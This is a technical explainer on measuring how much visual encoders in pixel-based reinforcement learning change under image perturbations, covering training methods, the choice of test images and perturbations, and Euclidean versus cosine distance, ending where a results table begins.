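# Measuring how sensitive visual encoders in reinforcement learning are to changes in their input images

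## What a visual encoder does and what it means for it to be sensitive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives information about its surroundings and uses a rule, called the policy, to choose an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return. Many authors discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1.

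The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The state is the underlying condition of the environment, and the next state and the reward depend on it. Much of this research uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. In its walking tasks, 24 numbers describe the pose and motion of a two-legged walker, and six numbers make up an action.

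An agent that acts from a camera receives an observation, here an image, instead of those 24 numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes such an observation as a high-dimensional and indirect representation of the state. The image can also be incomplete. One frame shows where a leg is but not which way it is swinging, so researchers commonly stack a few consecutive frames into one observation. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) stacks three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so the agent receives 63,504 numbers instead of 24.

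The encoder φ is a learned network that reduces the pixels of an observation x to a short vector z = φ(x), called the latent. The policy maps z to an action, and the value function Q(z, a) estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Both receive information about the image only through z, so if two images have the same latent, the agent treats them alike, however different they look to a person.

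Some papers do not distinguish in their notation between the state and the images the agent observes. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) treats the stack of images as if it were the state, and *PAMD* (Roh, Bae and Choi, 2026) likewise writes s for what the agent observes. In such papers, a "perturbation of the state" is usually a change to the image, and the robot itself does not move.

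### The small encoder of simulated control

Many of the experiments on encoder sensitivity use the same small encoder, which Yarats and colleagues specify in full. It begins with four convolutional layers. Each slides 3 × 3 grids of weights across its input to produce 32 maps of numbers, and a ReLU function then sets negative values to zero. The first layer moves its grids two pixels at a time, and the other three move theirs one. With no padding at the borders, the side of the image shrinks from 84 pixels to 41, 39, 37 and finally 35, which leaves 35 × 35 × 32 = 39,200 values. A fully connected layer turns these into 50 numbers, the latent. This layer has about 1.96 million weights, compared with about 30,000 in the four convolutional layers together, and each of its weights applies to a fixed position in the image. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that the latent stays the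 same when the image shifts sideways by a few pixels.

The encoder's last two steps are layer normalisation and a tanh function. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 50 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each. The tanh then squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. No coordinate can therefore change by more than 2, so the Euclidean distance between two latents cannot exceed 2√50, or about 14.1. A perturbation that multiplied all 50 numbers by the same positive factor before layer normalisation would barely change the latent.

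In this design, the policy and value networks share the convolutional layers, but each has its own fully connected layer on top. Each image therefore has two latents, and anyone reporting a sensitivity figure should say which one it describes.

*Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tree-pruning robot with a different encoder design. The encoder has five convolutional layers, each followed by layer normalisation, and a plain linear layer that outputs 64 numbers. Its input is a mask that marks where to cut and a map of motion in the image. Because there is no tanh at the end, its latents have no fixed bound, and a distance of 3 between them is hardly comparable to a distance of 3 in the 50-number design.

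### What shapes the encoder during training

The encoder's weights start out random, and the training signal determines which differences between images become differences between latents. The simplest signal is the reward. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which most of the agents discussed here use, trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). The critic's error on one step is (Q(z, a) − (r + γV(z′)))², where r is the reward just received and V(z′) is the estimated value of the next latent. Training updates the encoder's weights, as well as the critic's, to reduce this error.

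That signal is weak. Yarats and colleagues found that SAC reached a return of 33 from pixels and 974 from the true state on the task of making the walker walk, where a perfect episode scores 1,000. The gap was smaller for swinging up a pole on a cart, where SAC reached 758 from pixels and 860 from the true state. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) trained SAC on three tasks with encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Returns fell as the encoders grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

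Their remedy was image augmentation. They padded each side of an 84-by-84 image with four pixels, repeating the border, and cut out a random 84-by-84 window, so that the agent trained on pictures shifted by up to four pixels. With these shifts, the encoders of different sizes performed about equally well. Laskin and colleagues tried ten kinds of alteration, including cropping, colour changes and blacked-out patches, and applied the same alteration to every frame in a stack to preserve the information about motion.

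An auxiliary task gives the encoder something to predict besides reward, such as the image itself or a future latent. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the field into six classes, which include augmentation, auxiliary tasks, contrastive methods and methods that train latent distances to match a task-relevant distance. Six training recipes recur in the measurements of sensitivity:

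- SAC from pixels trains the encoder on the reinforcement learning losses alone, with no augmentation and no auxiliary task.
- SAC-AE, the method of Yarats and colleagues, adds a decoder that must rebuild the image from the latent.
- RAD, the method of Laskin and colleagues, feeds randomly altered images to an otherwise unchanged reinforcement learning algorithm.
- DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, combines random shifts with averages of the value function over several shifted copies of an image.
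- CURL, which Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel introduced in *CURL* (2020), adds a contrastive task, in which the latents of two altered versions of one frame stack must match each other better than they match those of other stacks.
- KSL, which McInroe, Schäfer and Albrecht introduced in *Learning Temporally-Consistent Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), augments the images and trains the encoder so that the present latent, combined with the actions that follow, predicts latents several steps ahead.

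McInroe and colleagues compared all six methods using the same encoder architecture, so differences between the latents come from the training and not from the architecture. But training with the same method can give different results, so a measurement on "the RAD encoder" applies to one training run, or a few. After 500,000 steps of a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, Laskin and colleagues report a return of 728 for RAD, while McInroe and colleagues, who ran the original code, report 406. For DrQ, Kostrikov and colleagues report 660, and McInroe and colleagues report 459. Batch size may explain part of the DrQ difference, since Kostrikov and colleagues used batches of 512 samples and McInroe and colleagues used 128 for every method.

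### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose a camera films the walker against a grey wall, and the walker earns reward for moving forward. If the wall turns red during a test, the walker's pose and best action stay the same.

Sensitivity to this perturbation is the distance between the latents φ(x) and φ(x̃), where x̃ is the image with the red wall. Invariance means that the latent does not change, and it always refers to a stated set of perturbations. An encoder may be invariant to the colour of the wall even though its latent changes a lot when the whole image shifts by four pixels.

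Robustness is a property of the whole agent. An agent is robust to the red wall if its return holds up when the wall is red, however much the latent changes. An agent can therefore be robust to a change that its encoder is sensitive to. Suppose the latent has three numbers, each between −1 and 1, and the policy sets the torque at the hip to the sum of the first two. With the grey wall the latent is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and with the red wall it is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9). The latent has moved by 0.8, which is large for that range, but the torque is 0.3 in both cases, so the robot keeps walking.

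An encoder that outputs (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) for every image has zero sensitivity to the wall and to everything else. The torque is 0.2 whether the robot is striding or falling over. This is called collapse, where different states have the same latent and the information about the robot's pose is lost. An agent with this encoder counts as robust only because its return is already so low that it can't fall much further, so anyone claiming robustness should also report the return.

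An encoder is temporally smooth if consecutive, unaltered observations in a trajectory have latents φ(xₜ) and φ(xₜ₊₁) that lie close together. McInroe and colleagues regard this as desirable because joint angles and other important quantities in these tasks change smoothly, so a latent that captures them should too. However, a smooth latent does not necessarily capture these quantities. If the wall fades from grey to red over an episode, an encoder that outputs only the wall's colour has smooth latents, and the constant encoder has the smoothest latents possible.

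Published experiments show the same gap between latent and behaviour. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that reconstructs the image cannot discard irrelevant detail, since the decoder must reproduce the clouds and buildings as well as the road. Yet when Yarats and colleagues put bouncing coloured balls behind their robots, SAC-AE, which reconstructs the image, performed well, while PlaNet and SLAC, two agents that rely on predicting the future, did much worse. With natural videos as the background, Zhang and colleagues found their own method, which has no decoder, substantially more robust than methods that reconstruct. The argument about decoders concerns what the latent contains, but both experiments measured return, and a policy can ignore balls that the latent encodes. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise earlier work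 for judging learned distances mainly by final returns.

### Which changes are irrelevant, and what an ideal encoder would do

This assumes we can tell which changes in an image are irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues count a feature of the scene as relevant if it affects the reward now, or if it affects something that will affect the reward later. For a driver, a slow lorry far down the road is relevant because it can affect the reward later, even though it doesn't yet, while the shape of the clouds is irrelevant.

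Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, gave the idea a precise setting, the exogenous block Markov decision process. A hidden cause z, which in this setting is not the latent, generates each observation x. Two different causes never generate the same observation; this is the block assumption, and it means that the image always contains enough information to identify its cause. The cause then splits into two parts, z = (s, ξ), and the parts evolve separately:

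T(z′ | z, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

The agent's action a appears only in the factor for s. The other part, ξ, changes according to its own rule and does not affect s. The starting values of s and ξ are also independent. Luo and colleagues define the reward as R(s, a), so ξ does not affect reward either. Efroni and colleagues give the example of an agent walking past a pond in a park, where s is the agent's position on the path and ξ covers the ducks, the ripples and the light. For the walker robot, s is the pose and motion of its body and ξ is the colour of the wall. ξ could also include a film playing on the wall, as long as the film does not respond to the robot.

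Under these assumptions, there is an ideal encoder φ* that maps every observation to its s and drops ξ. Actual encoders can fall short of it in two ways, which Efroni and colleagues call under-abstraction and over-abstraction. Under-abstraction keeps needless copies of one state, such as one for each arrangement of the ducks. Over-abstraction merges states that differ, which is the collapse described earlier. Efroni and colleagues attribute both errors to the training signal. A model trained to tell real transitions from fake ones can use the ducks as a clue, so it may learn to represent them. An encoder trained only to predict which action came between two consecutive observations may discard things the agent controls. An encoder that groups states by their rewards merges all of them as long as the agent has seen the same reward everywhere.

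The formalism has limits that matter in practice. If the wall turns exactly the colour of the robot's leg, the leg vanishes from the image, two poses can produce the same picture, and the block assumption fails. The best action has not changed, but no encoder could recover s from that observation, so the failure should not count against the encoder being tested. The split also puts some things in s that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a ball that the robot can kick without affecting its reward still responds to the robot's actions, so it cannot belong to ξ. An encoder that ignored the ball would differ from φ* but lose nothing that the task needs.

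Kostrikov and colleagues propose a test for a single alteration of an image that doesn't require specifying hidden causes. An alteration f is "optimality invariant" if Q(x, a) = Q(f(x), a) for every observation x and action a, meaning that each action has the same expected return in the altered image as in the original. A change in ξ alone passes when Q is the true value function of the best policy. Mirroring an image can fail because a robot walking forward then appears to walk backward, even though a mirrored cat is still a cat. They warn that many alterations that are safe in image classification would not preserve the reward in a control task.

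Luo and colleagues use the ideal encoder as a standard for learned ones. Their definition compares three observations, where x and x₊ show the same s with different ξ, and x₋ shows a different s. An encoder achieves perfect denoising if, for every such triplet, φ(x) = φ(x₊) and φ(x) ≠ φ(x₋). In the example, the same pose must have the same latent against the grey wall and the red wall, and any other pose must have a different one. The constant encoder satisfies the equality but not the inequality. Since trained networks almost never produce exactly equal vectors, Luo and colleagues also define a graded score, the denoising factor. Perfect denoising does not determine the scale of the latent space, because halving every number in a perfect encoder's latents halves the distances between them but preserves perfect denoising.

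## Choosing the test images and the perturbations

Measuring sensitivity requires a set of clean images and an altered version of each. The same encoder can look stable or fragile depending on the choice of images and alterations.

### Whose images to use

Test images usually come from trajectories recorded while a policy controls the robot. A trained expert produces images of a walker in mid-stride, whereas a policy that picks actions at random mostly produces images of a walker on the floor.

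Expert images show what the encoder will see if the agent performs well, and every encoder under test can receive the same ones. However, a weak agent may never have seen such poses. The SAC agent that barely learned to walk from pixels rarely saw a robot in full stride, so a large change in its latent on expert images may be due as much to the unfamiliar pose as to the red wall. Expert images also leave out the stumbles that occur after a perturbation disrupts the policy.

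Collecting the test images with the agent being tested avoids poses unfamiliar to it. Luo and colleagues compute their denoising factor on such images because an agent has no reason to filter noise out of observations it never encounters. But two agents will collect different images, so a difference in their scores may come from the images. Luo and colleagues also warn that a policy that keeps returning to similar states under varying noise can inflate the factor. This presumably happens through training, because for a fixed encoder, a narrower set of states brings randomly chosen images closer together, which lowers the factor. To make the comparison fairer, they also had a SAC agent collect the images for every method.

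Random trajectories are easy to collect but cover few states, which matters when one scales the result. In *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robot policy trained on recorded demonstrations and divided the movement of its latent by the average distance between latents of different scenes. Suppose the red wall moves the walker's latent by 0.6. Dividing by an average distance of 2.0 among striding poses gives 0.3, while dividing by 0.8 among poses on the floor gives 0.75, which makes the same encoder look two and a half times as sensitive.

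A sensible compromise is to pool images from several policies, test every encoder on the same pool, and report the results for each policy separately. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand in a row contain much less variety than a thousand spaced apart. In a related test of what can be predicted from the images, Gu and colleagues took 2,048 samples at evenly spaced points in their data and never split an episode between the training and test sets.

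### Editing the image or rendering the state again

One can make the altered version by editing the saved image, or by saving the simulator's state, changing the scene, and rendering that state again. Gu and colleagues did both. They applied five corruptions, including Gaussian blur, to finished images, and re-rendered the same states with different lighting or textures.

Editing pixels directly works on any picture, including one from a real camera, and gives exact control over the change. But it doesn't account for the geometry of the scene. Multiplying every pixel by 0.8 darkens the picture evenly, whereas moving a lamp moves the robot's shadow and brightens a different side of its leg. Rendering the changed scene gets these effects right, but it needs a simulator and is limited to what the simulator can draw.

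*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) applies the rendering approach to the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite. Its code changes colours, backgrounds and the camera just before the simulator draws each frame, without changing the physics.

An agent that acts in the altered scene may choose different actions, and its robot then soon reaches different poses. Comparing the tenth frames of a clean run and an altered run would mix the effect of the pose with the effect of the scenery. To get matched pairs, one can record the states of a single run and render each state twice, once with the original scenery and once with the altered scenery. Rendering both images with the original scenery also helps as a control, because any difference between their latents comes from the procedure.

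### The catalogue of perturbations

| Perturbation | What to change | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Add a random number to each pixel | Standard deviation of the numbers |
| Blur | Replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours | Width of the average |
| Shift | Move the picture and fill the gap at the border | Number of pixels |
| Erasing | Paint over a rectangle | Area of the rectangle |
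| Colour | Recolour the robot, other objects or the whole picture | Largest change per colour channel |
| Fixed background | Put a photograph behind the robot | Area it covers and its weight when blended with the original |
| Moving background | Play a video behind the robot | As for a photograph, plus the speed of the video |
| Lighting | Change the lamp's brightness, colour or direction | Change in brightness, colour or angle |
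| Camera pose | Move, turn or tilt the camera | Distance and angles |
| Worst-case change | Search for the small change that moves the latent furthest | Limit on the change per pixel |

The name of a perturbation doesn't specify which parts of the image it changes. In *VIGOR* (2026), a study of agents facing new visual conditions, the easy version of the video background covers only the sky, while the hard version covers everything except the robot, including the ground. Luo and colleagues add pixel noise only behind the robot, whereas noise over the whole image also degrades the view of the robot's legs.

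The size of a perturbation also needs a stated scale. Stone and colleagues use a difficulty β between 0 and 1. For colour, β is the largest change allowed in each channel. For the camera, β limits the viewing angles to πβ/2 and lets the distance range from (1 − 0.5β) to (1 + 1.5β) times the original. At β = 0.2, the viewing angles can reach 18 degrees and the distance can be 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. For backgrounds, β can be the weight given to a video when it is blended with the original sky.

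A worst-case change is the δ that makes ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a limit ε. By definition, random noise within the same limit can't move the latent further. The worst-case δ depends on the encoder, so two encoders tested with the same ε are tested on different perturbed images.

### Noise in a stack of frames

The agent reads motion from the differences between the frames in a stack. If one adds the same noise image n to two frames f₁ and f₂, it cancels in the difference:

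(f₂ + n) − (f₁ + n) = f₂ − f₁

Adding independent noise n₁ and n₂ to frames f₁ and f₂ changes their difference to f₂ − f₁ + (n₂ − n₁). If the noise has standard deviation σ, the extra term has a standard deviation of √2 σ. For σ = 0.05, that is about 0.07, which could hide a slow leg movement that changes a pixel by only 0.05.

Shifting all three frames in a stack two pixels to the right leaves the apparent motion unchanged. Shifting them by 0, 2 and −1 pixels makes a motionless leg appear to jump two pixels right and then three left. A large response to this second perturbation may be correct, because the altered stack looks like a robot that is moving differently.

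Whether to perturb all the frames in a stack identically or separately depends on what the perturbation represents. A camera mounted slightly off-centre shifts every frame equally, while a noisy sensor produces different noise in each frame. Adding noise to each frame before stacking imitates the sensor, because a frame then keeps the same noise in every observation that contains it.

A moving camera also changes how objects appear to move. *VIBR* (2023), which trains agents to ignore changes of view, tests them with a camera that turns by a random angle at every step but keeps the robot in the picture. Stone and colleagues instead let the camera drift smoothly, changing its velocity slightly at each step.

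### Testing whether a change is task-irrelevant

The optimality-invariance test of Kostrikov and colleagues needs the true value of every action, which nobody knows for most tasks. A practical alternative has two steps:

1. Start the simulator twice from the same state, once with the perturbation and once without, and replay the same actions. The states and rewards should match.
2. Train a fresh network on a mixture of clean and altered images to predict the parts of the state that matter for the task, including the goal. On new images, its error should be about as low for altered images as for clean ones.

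The first step catches changes to the physics or the reward. An edit to a saved image passes it automatically, because the edit doesn't affect the simulator. The second step checks that the image still identifies the state. The mixture of training images matters because a network trained only on mirrored images could learn to undo the mirroring, but one trained on both original and mirrored images may be unable to tell a robot on the left from a mirrored robot on the right. Passing this step is good evidence that the image still identifies the state, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the network may have been too small or had too few examples.

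Whether a perturbation is irrelevant to the task depends on the image. For example, if a robot arm must touch a target near the edge of the image, a shift of four pixels may push the target out of view. The best action is the same, but the image no longer shows where the target is. The same shift is harmless when the target is in the middle. One should therefore check each perturbed image and set aside those that no longer show the target.

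Shifting an image can misrepresent an object's position even when everything stays in view. Stone and colleagues use a fixed camera for the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. If the image is 84 pixels wide and covers 4.2 metres of track, a four-pixel shift makes the cart appear 20 centimetres from where it is, unless the ends of the track or marks on the floor show its true position. This may not matter much in practice. In their experiments without distractions, SAC scored 843 on this task when trained with random crops, which shift the image in a similar way, and 384 without them.

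Whether an encoder should ignore a colour change depends on the task. If the agent must push the red cube and leave the green one alone, swapping the two colours changes the best action, so the encoder needs to detect the swap. Recolouring the table doesn't change the best action. Stone and colleagues recolour every body in the scene, which is suitable only where the agent doesn't need colour to tell objects apart.

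### Perturbations from training and new ones

DrQ trains its encoder on images shifted by up to four pixels, and SAC-AE does not. A test with three-pixel shifts therefore measures whether DrQ's encoder learned to handle a change included in its training, while the same change is new to SAC-AE's encoder. Comparing the two on this test alone gives little evidence of how either would respond to blur.

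Luo and colleagues therefore separate tests where the irrelevant part of the scene follows the training distribution from tests where it follows a different one. Tests of the first kind can still differ in whether the encoder has already seen the exact image. The fixed photograph is the one the agent trained on, so the encoder could memorise it, while the pixel noise is generated by the same rule as in training but each noise image is new.

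Background videos that an agent hasn't seen in training are a harder test than familiar ones. Stone and colleagues trained agents on varying numbers of background videos, then tested them on those videos and on 30 others. As the number of training videos increased, scores on the familiar videos fell, while scores on the new ones rose at first and then levelled off. If they had tested only on familiar videos, more variety in training would have seemed to make the agents worse.

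A report should state how new the perturbation was, such as whether it used a new video, a familiar kind of change at greater strength, or a kind of change that training never included.

### Sorting shifts by what changes

The perturbations so far leave the robot and its task alone. Other shifts do not, and the word "robustness" often covers all of them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by splitting one step of interaction into its parts. With o for the observation and the other symbols as before, they write:

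p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change, which gives five kinds of shift:

- The initial state changes if the walker starts lying down instead of standing.
- The observation given the state changes if the camera becomes noisy.
- The implementation of the policy changes if someone runs the same trained network with less precise numbers.
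- The transitions change if the floor becomes slippery.
- The reward changes if the same movement earns a different amount.

The first factor counts as a separate source only at the start of an episode, because later states follow from the transitions. Wibowo and colleagues also record whether the change happens between training and testing, during continuing interaction, or both. They limit any claim of robustness to the combinations that someone has tested.

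Tests of encoder sensitivity mostly concern the second kind, p(o | s). Whether a new background belongs there depends on how the state is defined. Here the state includes only what affects the future and the reward, so a red wall changes p(o | s). In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the background is part of ξ, the irrelevant part of the hidden cause, so a new background video changes how ξ starts and evolves.

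The images alone may not reveal a shift. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is mirrored, so it still sees "left" 70 per cent of the time. The shift may only become apparent when the agent moves.

### Static and runtime shifts

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 42 kinds of perturbation to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and sorts them by when they begin. Of the 42, 22 are static, meaning they are set before the robot starts and stay fixed. The other 20 are runtime shifts, which begin during the task, for example while the robot is reaching for an object. Some runtime shifts are temporary, such as an object briefly blocking the camera, and others last.

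The designers applied these perturbations to 40 tasks and kept 1,648 valid combinations, of which 335 belong to eight tasks reserved for testing. Each perturbation comes with a condition meant to keep the task possible. For example, a new obstacle must leave a free path, and a new table texture must not change the friction. To check this, the designers reviewed every combination in six rounds and watched two runs of each one per round.

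A change can leave the task valid in this sense and still be relevant to it. Some of the static shifts move the object that the robot must grasp. The instruction stays the same, but the arm has to reach a different place, so the latent should change. Recolouring the object or replacing the table's texture is a better test of invariance.

The benchmark also groups its perturbations into six categories. A camera in a new fixed position counts as a change of observation, while a camera that moves during the task counts as a change of environment. The average "observation" scores in the static and runtime tests therefore cover different perturbations, so comparing them requires care.

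Matched pairs, in which the same kind of change is made either before the start or during the task, are more informative. LingBot-VA, one of the 17 robot policies in the benchmark, succeeded in 6.3 per cent of runs when the camera had moved before the start and in 60.8 per cent when it moved during the task. The order reversed when the receiving object, such as the plate, was moved: the policy succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs when this happened before the start and in 29.2 per cent when it happened during the task. The scores alone don't establish why, but a plausible explanation is that a late camera change leaves the robot some time with a normal view, while a plate that moves late can spoil a plan already under way.

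Stone and colleagues use "dynamic" differently, to mean scenery that changes smoothly from the first frame onwards. They found that whether the scenery moved or stayed fixed during an episode seemed to make no difference for agents trained without distractions.

### Which changes proved hard

Stone and colleagues trained agents on clean images and then raised the difficulty of one distraction at a time. The best methods lost half their score at a colour difficulty of 0.6, a camera difficulty of 0.2, or a blending weight below 0.1 for unseen backgrounds. On these scales, the methods were most sensitive to backgrounds, then camera changes, then colour changes. But the scales are not comparable, so a difficulty of 0.2 does not mean the same amount of change for colour as it does for the camera.

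*KAGE-Bench* (2026) varies one visual feature at a time in 34 pairs of training and test settings. Changes to the background and lighting caused the worst failures. Changes to the agent's appearance had comparatively mild effects, which fits the mild effect of colour in the earlier experiments.

Results for lighting are less consistent. Gu and colleagues compared ten robot policies on LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of the LIBERO tasks, and all ten did better under changed lighting than under a changed camera. π₀, for example, succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time under changed lighting and 13.8 per cent under a changed camera. These policies are large models that learn from demonstrations, and the tasks and strengths of lighting also differ from those behind the earlier result, so both results can be right.

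Training also changes the order of difficulty. When Luo and colleagues trained and tested agents with the same kind of background, grey videos were barely more difficult than a clean background for SAC. Pixel noise, redrawn at every step, was the hardest of their six settings. They leave the reason open, though false motion between frames may contribute.

Combined changes can lower the score more than their separate effects suggest. Stone and colleagues found that the joint loss was more than multiplicative, so if one change left 80 per cent of the score and another left 70 per cent, both together would leave less than 56 per cent. This is a reason to test each change alone before combining them. The difficulty levels in *VIBR* make this hard, because moving from the first level of distraction to the second adds camera movement and also doubles the number of videos, and either could cause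 a fall in return.

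## Measuring the distance between clean and perturbed latents

Once the images and perturbations are fixed, the measurement itself is simple:

1. Take N clean images, x₁ to x_N, and use the same ones for every encoder.
2. Perturb each image K times with different random draws, and save the results so that every encoder receives identical pictures.
3. Freeze the encoder's weights and compute the latents of all the clean and perturbed images.
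4. Compute the distance d between each perturbed image's latent and the latent of its own clean original.
5. Average over the K versions and the N images.
6. Repeat with encoders trained from other random seeds, and report the mean and the spread across seeds.
7. Repeat for every checkpoint saved during training.

Step 5 gives one number per encoder, where x̃ᵢₖ is the kth perturbed version of image xᵢ:

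S = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ d(φ(xᵢ), φ(x̃ᵢₖ))

Each image needs several draws because a black rectangle may land on the walker's leg in one draw and on empty wall in the next. The average can also hide the images whose latents move furthest. An average of 0.1 could mean that every latent moved by 0.1, or that 95 per cent moved by 0.02 and the rest by 1.62. A few very wrong latents may be enough to make a walker fall, so a high percentile is worth reporting next to the mean.

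The spread in step 6 has to come from separate training runs. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, adds clutter to a scene while holding the simulator's state fixed, and reports each mean distance with a standard deviation over image pairs. That standard deviation measures how much the distance varies between pairs, but not how much the result would change if someone retrained the encoder.

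Papers should describe the noise they add more fully than they usually do. *AVL-JEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict how a scene will change, does this well. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 independently to each pixel of the current image, before normalising the pixel values. The goal image stays clean, each state gets three noise draws, and the random seed is 123. The reader must still infer the scale of the noise. It is added to pixel values between 0 and 255, where a standard deviation of 0.05 would disappear once the values were rounded to whole numbers, so the 0.05 is presumably a fraction of the range, or about 13 grey levels.

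Some encoders also complicate step 3. The encoder in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reads the whole history of images and actions and outputs a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its latent. The standard deviation is 0.01, so encoding the same history twice gives slightly different latents. If the latent had 50 numbers, two draws would typically lie 0.1 apart even without a perturbation. Comparing the means of the distributions avoids this sampling noise. Because the encoder also reads earlier images, the tester must specify whether the perturbation affects only the latest image or all of them.

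### Euclidean and cosine distance

Most experiments use one of two distances. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two latents z and z̃:

d_E(z, z̃) = √(Σⱼ (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ)²)

Cosine distance depends on the angle between them:

d_C(z, z̃) = 1 − (z · z̃) / (‖z‖ ‖z̃‖)

Cosine distance is 0 when the latents point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, so higher values mean less change.

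Cosine distance ignores vector length, so it can be 0 even when a perturbation changes the policy's action. Suppose a perturbation moves a latent from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.4). The direction is the same, so the cosine distance is 0, while the Euclidean distance is 0.67. If the policy sets a torque to the sum of the latent's two components, the torque rises from 0.3 to 1.2.

Cosine distance also depends on the location of the origin, while Euclidean distance does not. The latents (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding 0.8 to every number gives (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), and the cosine distance drops to 0.007. The Euclidean distance is 0.14 in both cases, and a policy that first subtracts 0.8 from every number would act exactly as before. An encoder whose latents all share a large constant part can therefore look very stable under cosine distance. Subtracting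 the mean latent of the clean test images from every latent before computing the cosine distance removes most of this effect.

Both distances treat all coordinates alike, whether or not the policy uses them.

For latents scaled to length one, the two measures carry the same information. If u and v have length one, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(u · v) = 2 d_C(u, v)

This matters when a training method already minimises one of these distances. *VIGOR* trains its encoder with a loss equal to the squared Euclidean distance between the length-normalised latents of a mildly altered image and one strongly altered by blending in a random photograph. By the identity above, that loss is twice the cosine distance. Testing this encoder with blended photographs and cosine distance would therefore largely measure how well training had reduced the loss.

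The identity also helps in interpreting published results. *Copper-Policy* (2026), another study of robot manipulation, compares 8,000 pairs of clean and perturbed images. An encoder trained with an added prediction objective had a mean normalised Euclidean distance of 0.134 and a cosine similarity of 0.990. Without the objective, the values were 0.344 and 0.932. The paper uses the two measures together as evidence that the objective changes both the direction and the magnitude of the encoder's response. But for vectors of length one, cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.932 correspond to Euclidean distances of about 0.14 and 0.37, close to the reported values. Changes in direction could therefore account for nearly all of the Euclidean distance, which probably adds little evidence beyond the cosine similarity.

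Euclidean distance is also hard to compare between encoders with latents of different sizes, because it grows with the square root of the number of coordinates when each changes by the same amount. The two encoders in *RoboMP-DINOv2* output 768 and 256 numbers, so equal changes per coordinate would make the distance about 1.7 times as large for the 768-number latent. The study instead reports cosine distance and relative Euclidean distance, which normally means the distance divided by the length of the clean latent. By both measures, the 256-number encoder's latents moved less in four of the five settings, the exception being a two-armed stacking task with added clutter.

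### Multiplying every latent by ten

In the earlier example of the walker and the red wall, the policy set the hip torque to the sum of the latent's first two numbers. A second encoder could produce latents that are always a tenth as large, with a policy that multiplies the sum of their first two numbers by ten.

| | Small latents | Latents multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clean latent | (0.05, −0.02, 0.01) | (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) |
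| Latent with the red wall | (0.05, −0.02, 0.09) | (0.5, −0.2, 0.9) |
| Torque, clean and with the red wall | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Cosine distance | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Two agents can behave identically on every image even though the Euclidean distance between clean and perturbed latents is ten times larger for one encoder than for the other. Ordinary training allows this because the first layer of a policy network can compensate for any change in the latents' scale by adjusting its weights. Ranking encoders by raw Euclidean distance therefore partly ranks them by the size of their latents. The usual remedy is to divide this distance by the typical distance between latents of different states, which also helps detect collapse.

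The 50-number encoder common in simulated control has tanh outputs, which cap the distance between two latents at about 14.1. A distance of 0.5 is therefore under 4 per cent of the maximum. The cap reduces the problem but does not remove it, because one encoder's latents may still cluster near zero while another's fill the range.

The tanh can also hide a perturbation. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.76, but raising its input from 3 to 4 raises its output by only 0.004. An encoder whose outputs are mostly close to −1 or 1 will look insensitive to small changes, although a large enough change can still move an output by almost 2.

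### The KSL perturbation test

McInroe and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. They collected ten episodes with a fully trained agent on the walker-walking task, one of the harder tasks in their benchmark. Each episode lasts 1,000 simulator steps and each action lasts two, so the ten episodes contain about 5,000 observations.

They then trained encoders with six methods for 100,000 steps, using five random seeds per method, and saved the weights every 5,000 steps. This gave 20 checkpoints per run and 100 encoders per method, from only five independent training runs. For each type of perturbation (random shifts, random erasing and Gaussian noise), they made three altered versions of every observation, encoded them all and averaged the Euclidean distances between the clean and perturbed latents.

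| Method | Augments images | Auxiliary task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
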